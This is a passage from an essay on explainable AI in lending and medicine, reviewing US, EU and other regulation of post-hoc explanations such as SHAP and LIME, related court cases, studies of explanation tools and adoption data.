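Restricting a black-box model to part of the task can keep much of its benefit. Suppose a lender wants to consider letters from self-employed applicants. A language model could extract a few facts from each letter, such as years in business and unpaid invoices, along with the sentence that supports each one. A points system would then make the decision. The language model remains a black box, but staff and applicants can check its output against the letter. If the lender checked 3,000 letters and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 0.1%, and the affected applicants could see the extracted facts and correct them. The lender would lose whatever else the language model could have inferred from the letters, including some things the lender should not use.

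If nobody can test a system on real outcomes or check its output before acting on it, a good explanation is the only remaining reason to trust it. The evidence from planted hints and persuasive wrong answers suggests that a good explanation is not enough for a decision about someone's liberty or medical treatment.

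## What regulators, courts and lenders have done

Officials in the United States and at the Bank for International Settlements have repeated the criticisms of post-hoc explanations but drawn almost opposite conclusions about black-box models. In a 2022 document, the American consumer finance regulator told lenders not to use a model if they couldn't give accurate reasons for its refusals. In 2025, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements proposed that regulators sometimes allow models that are hard to explain. The American regulator has since withdrawn its document, and the paper was only a proposal.

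### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required specific reasons since Congress amended it in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

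The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this rule to black-box models in its guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under the circular, lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

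A footnote to the circular states that post-hoc explanations approximate models, that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is a weaker form of Rudin's criticism that explanations are false. She argues that a simple approximation must be wrong somewhere, while the bureau asked lenders to check whether theirs was accurate. The circular was stricter in one respect, because it made no exception for accuracy, while Rudin's proposed ban would allow a black box that is more accurate than any interpretable model.

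The circular also quotes the official interpretations of Regulation B, which require the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car. If the real reason isn't on the sample form, ticking the closest one isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore comply by listing "income" without telling the applicant how much more she would need, or whether more would help.

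The interpretations also let lenders choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender with a points system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant has 60 points:

| Factor | Her points | Average for all applicants | Shortfall | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
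|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 30 | 45 | 15 | 33 | 3 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 28 | 8 |
| Savings | 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Credit history is the main reason under the first comparison, and income is the main reason under the second. Apart from the minus signs, the figures from these comparisons are also the model's SHAP values for the two comparison groups. Regulators had therefore accepted one form of the disagreement problem, in models simple enough to read, long before it had that name.

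### What remains after the circular's withdrawal

The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it gave three reasons: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it didn't think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. The bureau also said that some of its guidance went beyond the law, but it didn't say that this circular did. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau didn't question the analysis in any of the documents in its notice. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that officials had come to trust post-hoc explanations.

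The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not remove it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also notes. The CFPB's official interpretations still include a section on the statement of specific reasons. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons can still break the law, whether the reasons came from SHAP or a loan officer.

However, the lender is less likely to face consequences. The bureau said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritize pursuing companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal agencies and the states can still act, and applicants can sue. But an applicant would first have to discover that the reasons were wrong, which is difficult without access to the model.

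The bureau's pressure seems to have had some effect while it lasted. In January 2025 the bureau reported that its examiners had looked at credit card lenders' scoring models, some with more than a thousand input variables. For the notices, the examiners had told lenders to test and validate their methods for selecting the principal reasons for a refusal, rather than to replace the models.

### Testing decisions for discrimination

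Bordt and colleagues think an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions. A later change to Regulation B has made some of these tests less useful. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to the notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results, even if the lender didn't intend them. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau will no longer use this kind of statistical analysis under the Act.

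A regulator can compare approval rates for men and women, but under the bureau's rule an unexplained gap is no longer enough to establish a violation. The United States has kept the duty to explain, which Bordt and colleagues consider weak protection, and reduced the legal force of the test they prefer. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the changes on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

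Other American authorities are more concerned with the data lenders use. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). This concern would remain even if SHAP explained lenders' models perfectly.

A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A refused applicant could spot a wrongly recorded debt even if SHAP didn't rank debt among the main reasons for the refusal. None of the three criticisms applies to a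 list of data. But the list won't reveal a fault in the model, and if it has hundreds of entries, the applicant may not read far enough to find the mistake.

### Financial supervisors and waivers for complex models

The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, has the clearest link to the academic criticisms. It lists five weaknesses of explanation methods. Explanations can be inaccurate (it cites Rudin), they can mislead (Lakkaraju and Bastani), and there is no agreed standard for correct ones (Bordt and colleagues). Small changes in the data can also alter an explanation drastically, and an explanation may not hold for a wider population.

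Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that complex models would have difficulty meeting many existing rules on model risk, because a bank's directors, validators and staff are supposed to understand a model well enough to challenge it. The rules also call for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and models that are hard to explain tend to be rated riskier, so explanations matter most for these models.

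A few supervisors come close to Rudin's position. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates holds that a model bought from another company isn't fit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues prefer a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The bank would have to test whether the model's outputs are stable, monitor them, keep people involved and be ready to stop using the model quickly. Developers might also have to justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one under varied conditions, a requirement that resembles Rudin's milder proposal.

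For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, they suggest either limiting the models to certain kinds of risk or setting a stricter output floor. The floor in Basel III, the international banking rules, prevents a bank's own models from reducing its total requirement below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gave £100 million and the bank's model gave £60 million, the bank would have to hold £72.5 million, or £85 million if the floor for black boxes were 85%.

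Such a floor limits the damage even if nobody understands the model. The other safeguards are less dependable. Stability tests would detect a model that gave the same applicant different scores on different days, but not one that consistently marked down applicants from a particular postcode. Human oversight failed in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, where clinicians did worse with a biased model than alone. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also recommend using several explanation methods, which helps only if the bank investigates conflicts between them.

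Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23, its rules on model risk, in September 2025. The new rules cover AI and take effect on 1 May 2027. In July 2026, Friesen wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2023 draft included an explicit expectation that validators would make sure the relevant people could understand a model. The original guideline dates from 2017, so supervisors were worried about poorly understood models before Rudin's paper.

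### The European right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't provided this information, and a second Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to disclose.

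On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the firm had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A firm that says the information is a trade secret must give it to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

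The ruling largely settled whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, describes as the main point of contention. It bears on the criticisms about falsity and manipulability, though it doesn't rest on any of the three. A surrogate model that reaches the same scores by a different route doesn't describe the procedure the firm actually applied. On manipulability, the ruling means that a firm can no longer decide alone what to keep secret, though it may still be able to choose which of many true counterfactuals to give.

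This right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The right doesn't apply unless she merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice brought more decisions under the right by holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. Many decisions may still fall outside it. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, only 2% of British financial firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decision-making.

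Two newer EU laws don't require the decision to be fully automated:

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026 |
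| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, that have legal or similarly significant adverse effects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 originally |

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's main duties for listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation in Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

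Article 86 may also be easier to satisfy than its title, "right to explanation", suggests. A bank might say that the system produced a risk score, that a loan officer reviewed it, and that high debts and a short job history were decisive. The bank needs to know how the model works only for the last part. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study of cases before European courts and data protection authorities, finds that the GDPR right has raised questions about its scope and content and how to balance it against other interests, and argues that the AI Act's version raises similar questions.

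### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

The Court of Justice wants people to be able to challenge a decision, but Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanations give them too little information to do so. A loan applicant who wants recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change, whereas one who contests it believes that she would have repaid the loan and needs evidence that the bank was wrong.

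Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model refuses an applicant earning £34,900 but would accept her on £35,000. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval at £35,000 rather than the refusal. Similarly, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. If that is absurd and LIME fits the model well enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for some cases close to hers, but the decision about her may still be correct.

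Freiesleben and colleagues prove results of this kind for counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, even when the person's intuitions about lending are right. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the bank has little reason to reverse a decision on such evidence. Those intuitions can also be wrong. If the two similar applicants are 17 and 18, for example, the bank is right to treat them differently.

An applicant would have a better case if she could show that the bank held wrong data about her and that the model would accept her with the right data. For that she needs to see her data and run the model on a few altered inputs. She could also present facts the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues would have the bank tell her, too, how often equally well-supported models disagree about her. If a share $q$ of those models would approve her,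 and the bank's model is in effect a random draw from them, the probability that it draws the wrong conclusion from her data is at least

$$\min(q,\,1-q)$$

Suppose that 30 of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would refuse. Whichever decision her data justify, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so the chance of error is at least 30%. That is a good reason for someone at the bank to review her application, but it seems too weak to justify reversing the refusal automatically, because most of the models would also refuse her.

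Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. They doubt that an organisation should automate decisions if it can't help people contest them. They say the GDPR arguably entitles people to the evidence the researchers recommend, since it mentions correcting inaccurate data and letting people express their point of view. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling doesn't go that far, and it doesn't require a bank to train 100 models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be costly and expose proprietary information, and they leave open who would supply the evidence if a bank is unwilling.

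*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the law needs justifications, meaning reasons why a decision was right, rather than explanations of how a model produced it. A perfectly faithful SHAP explanation could show that the model lowered an applicant's score for owning an old car, but it would not show that a bank should do so.

Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) worked out what European law on data protection, fiduciary duties, product safety and liability requires of explanation methods. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods fall short, especially on correctness. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) systematically reviewed research that tries to connect law with explainable AI and found that most of it fails to. A company's lawyers may therefore get little help from this research in deciding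 whether SHAP satisfies a particular law.

Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the researchers behind the theorems on informative explanations, is due to speak about the AI Act in Paris on 9 December 2026. In her abstract in the programme of NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, she questions using post-hoc explanations for complex models in a legal context, because most are informative only about functions that are already simple. She suggests adding a concrete, valid interpretation to each explanation. For example, a bank might state the range of incomes over which its advice holds. Her criticism would be a reason to improve explanations before relying on them in law, but not necessarily to abandon the models.

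### Court cases about secret models

Court cases have sometimes stopped public bodies from using models that outsiders could not check. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had violated due process by evaluating them with a secret formula. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because it was not transparent enough to verify.

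The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more lenient in 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing despite the model's secrecy, as long as the scores weren't the deciding factor and judges received written warnings about their limitations.

These cases show that an organisation can lose the use of its model because the model is opaque. None of them was about LIME or SHAP, however. In Houston and Wisconsin, a company was protecting a trade secret, and publishing the formula would have answered much of the complaint. The cases therefore support Rudin's objection to secrecy more than her objection to post-hoc explanations.

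### Tests of explanation tools for lending

Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University worked with FinRegLab, an American research organisation, to test whether explanation tools could help lenders meet their legal duties. They applied open-source tools and commercial tools from seven companies to simple and complex models of credit risk. The results were first published in 2022, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*.

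The researchers tested each tool's explanations of refusals by changing the features the tool had identified and measuring how much the model's prediction moved. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered, even in complex models. But the tools varied in quality, and none was best at every task regulators require of lenders.

These results are more encouraging than Huang and Marques-Silva's finding that the SHAP tool rarely got a whole ranking right. The FinRegLab test was easier, since a tool could do well by naming influential features without ranking every feature correctly. That is closer to what a refusal notice needs. But Regulation B also forbids leaving out a principal reason, and a tool could name four influential features and miss a fifth that mattered more. The companies also knew researchers were evaluating their tools. A lender that runs free software with its default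 settings might get worse results.

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Scott Nelson and Spiess asked whether a regulator should restrict lenders to simple models or allow complex ones and require explanations. They argue that an explanation that summarises a model's average behaviour is usually inefficient, because it may omit what the regulator is worried about. An explanation aimed at a particular concern, such as racial disparities, can do better. In consumer lending data, they found that complex models regulated with targeted explanations outperformed fully transparent models for both the lender and the regulator.

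This is some of the best evidence against a general ban on black-box lending models. But it depends on the regulator knowing what to ask and the lender being unable to interfere with the answer. It also doesn't help a refused applicant much, because an explanation of how the model affects racial groups won't tell her why the lender refused her.

### Adoption in finance and medicine

More British financial firms used AI in 2024 than in 2022, according to Bank of England surveys, and academic criticisms of explainable AI multiplied over the same period. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that half of the firms in the 2024 survey only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies supplied the models. They also mention that Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk.

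The criticisms may have made financial firms more cautious in ways that adoption totals don't show. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe firms as cautious about using AI in critical activities, especially those involving customers. In an industry survey they cite, firms raised explainability with supervisors more often than any other issue. But the surveys can't separate doubts about SHAP from other reasons for caution, such as fear of a fine.

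Medical use has grown faster. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised 6 AI-enabled medical devices in 2015 and 223 in 2023, and its list had passed 1,200 by July 2025. In surveys of American hospitals, the share using predictive AI connected to patient records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. These figures include some simple models, so they don't measure black-box use exactly, but many of the devices analyse medical images, for which black-box networks are the usual choice.

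This growth is compatible with the critics' advice, because Ghassemi and colleagues and Babic and colleagues urged regulators to demand better validation, not to ban black boxes. A better test of medicine's response is whether hospitals validate their models. In a 2023 survey, 61% of the American hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

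American law also gives software makers an incentive to explain their products' recommendations. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises clinicians isn't regulated as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses scans doesn't qualify. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons will notice bad advice, but the experiments with explanations give only mixed support for this.

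Federal rules on health records were closer to the approach of Hatherley and colleagues. From January 2025, certified record systems had to give users information about how developers had trained and tested the predictive tools supplied with them. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping this requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

No published data appear to link the criticisms to less use of black-box models. Rising use of these models doesn't rule out an effect, because it might have risen faster without the criticisms. Banks must send a notice with reasons when they refuse a loan, but usually not when they flag fraud, so a researcher with access to their records could compare the models they use for each. If the 2022 circular discouraged black boxes, their use for loan decisions should have lagged behind their use for fraud detection after 2022 and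 started to catch up after May 2025. But this comparison would measure the effect of a legal duty to give accurate reasons rather than the effect of the criticisms themselves, since a bank might respond to that duty without having heard of the disagreement problem.
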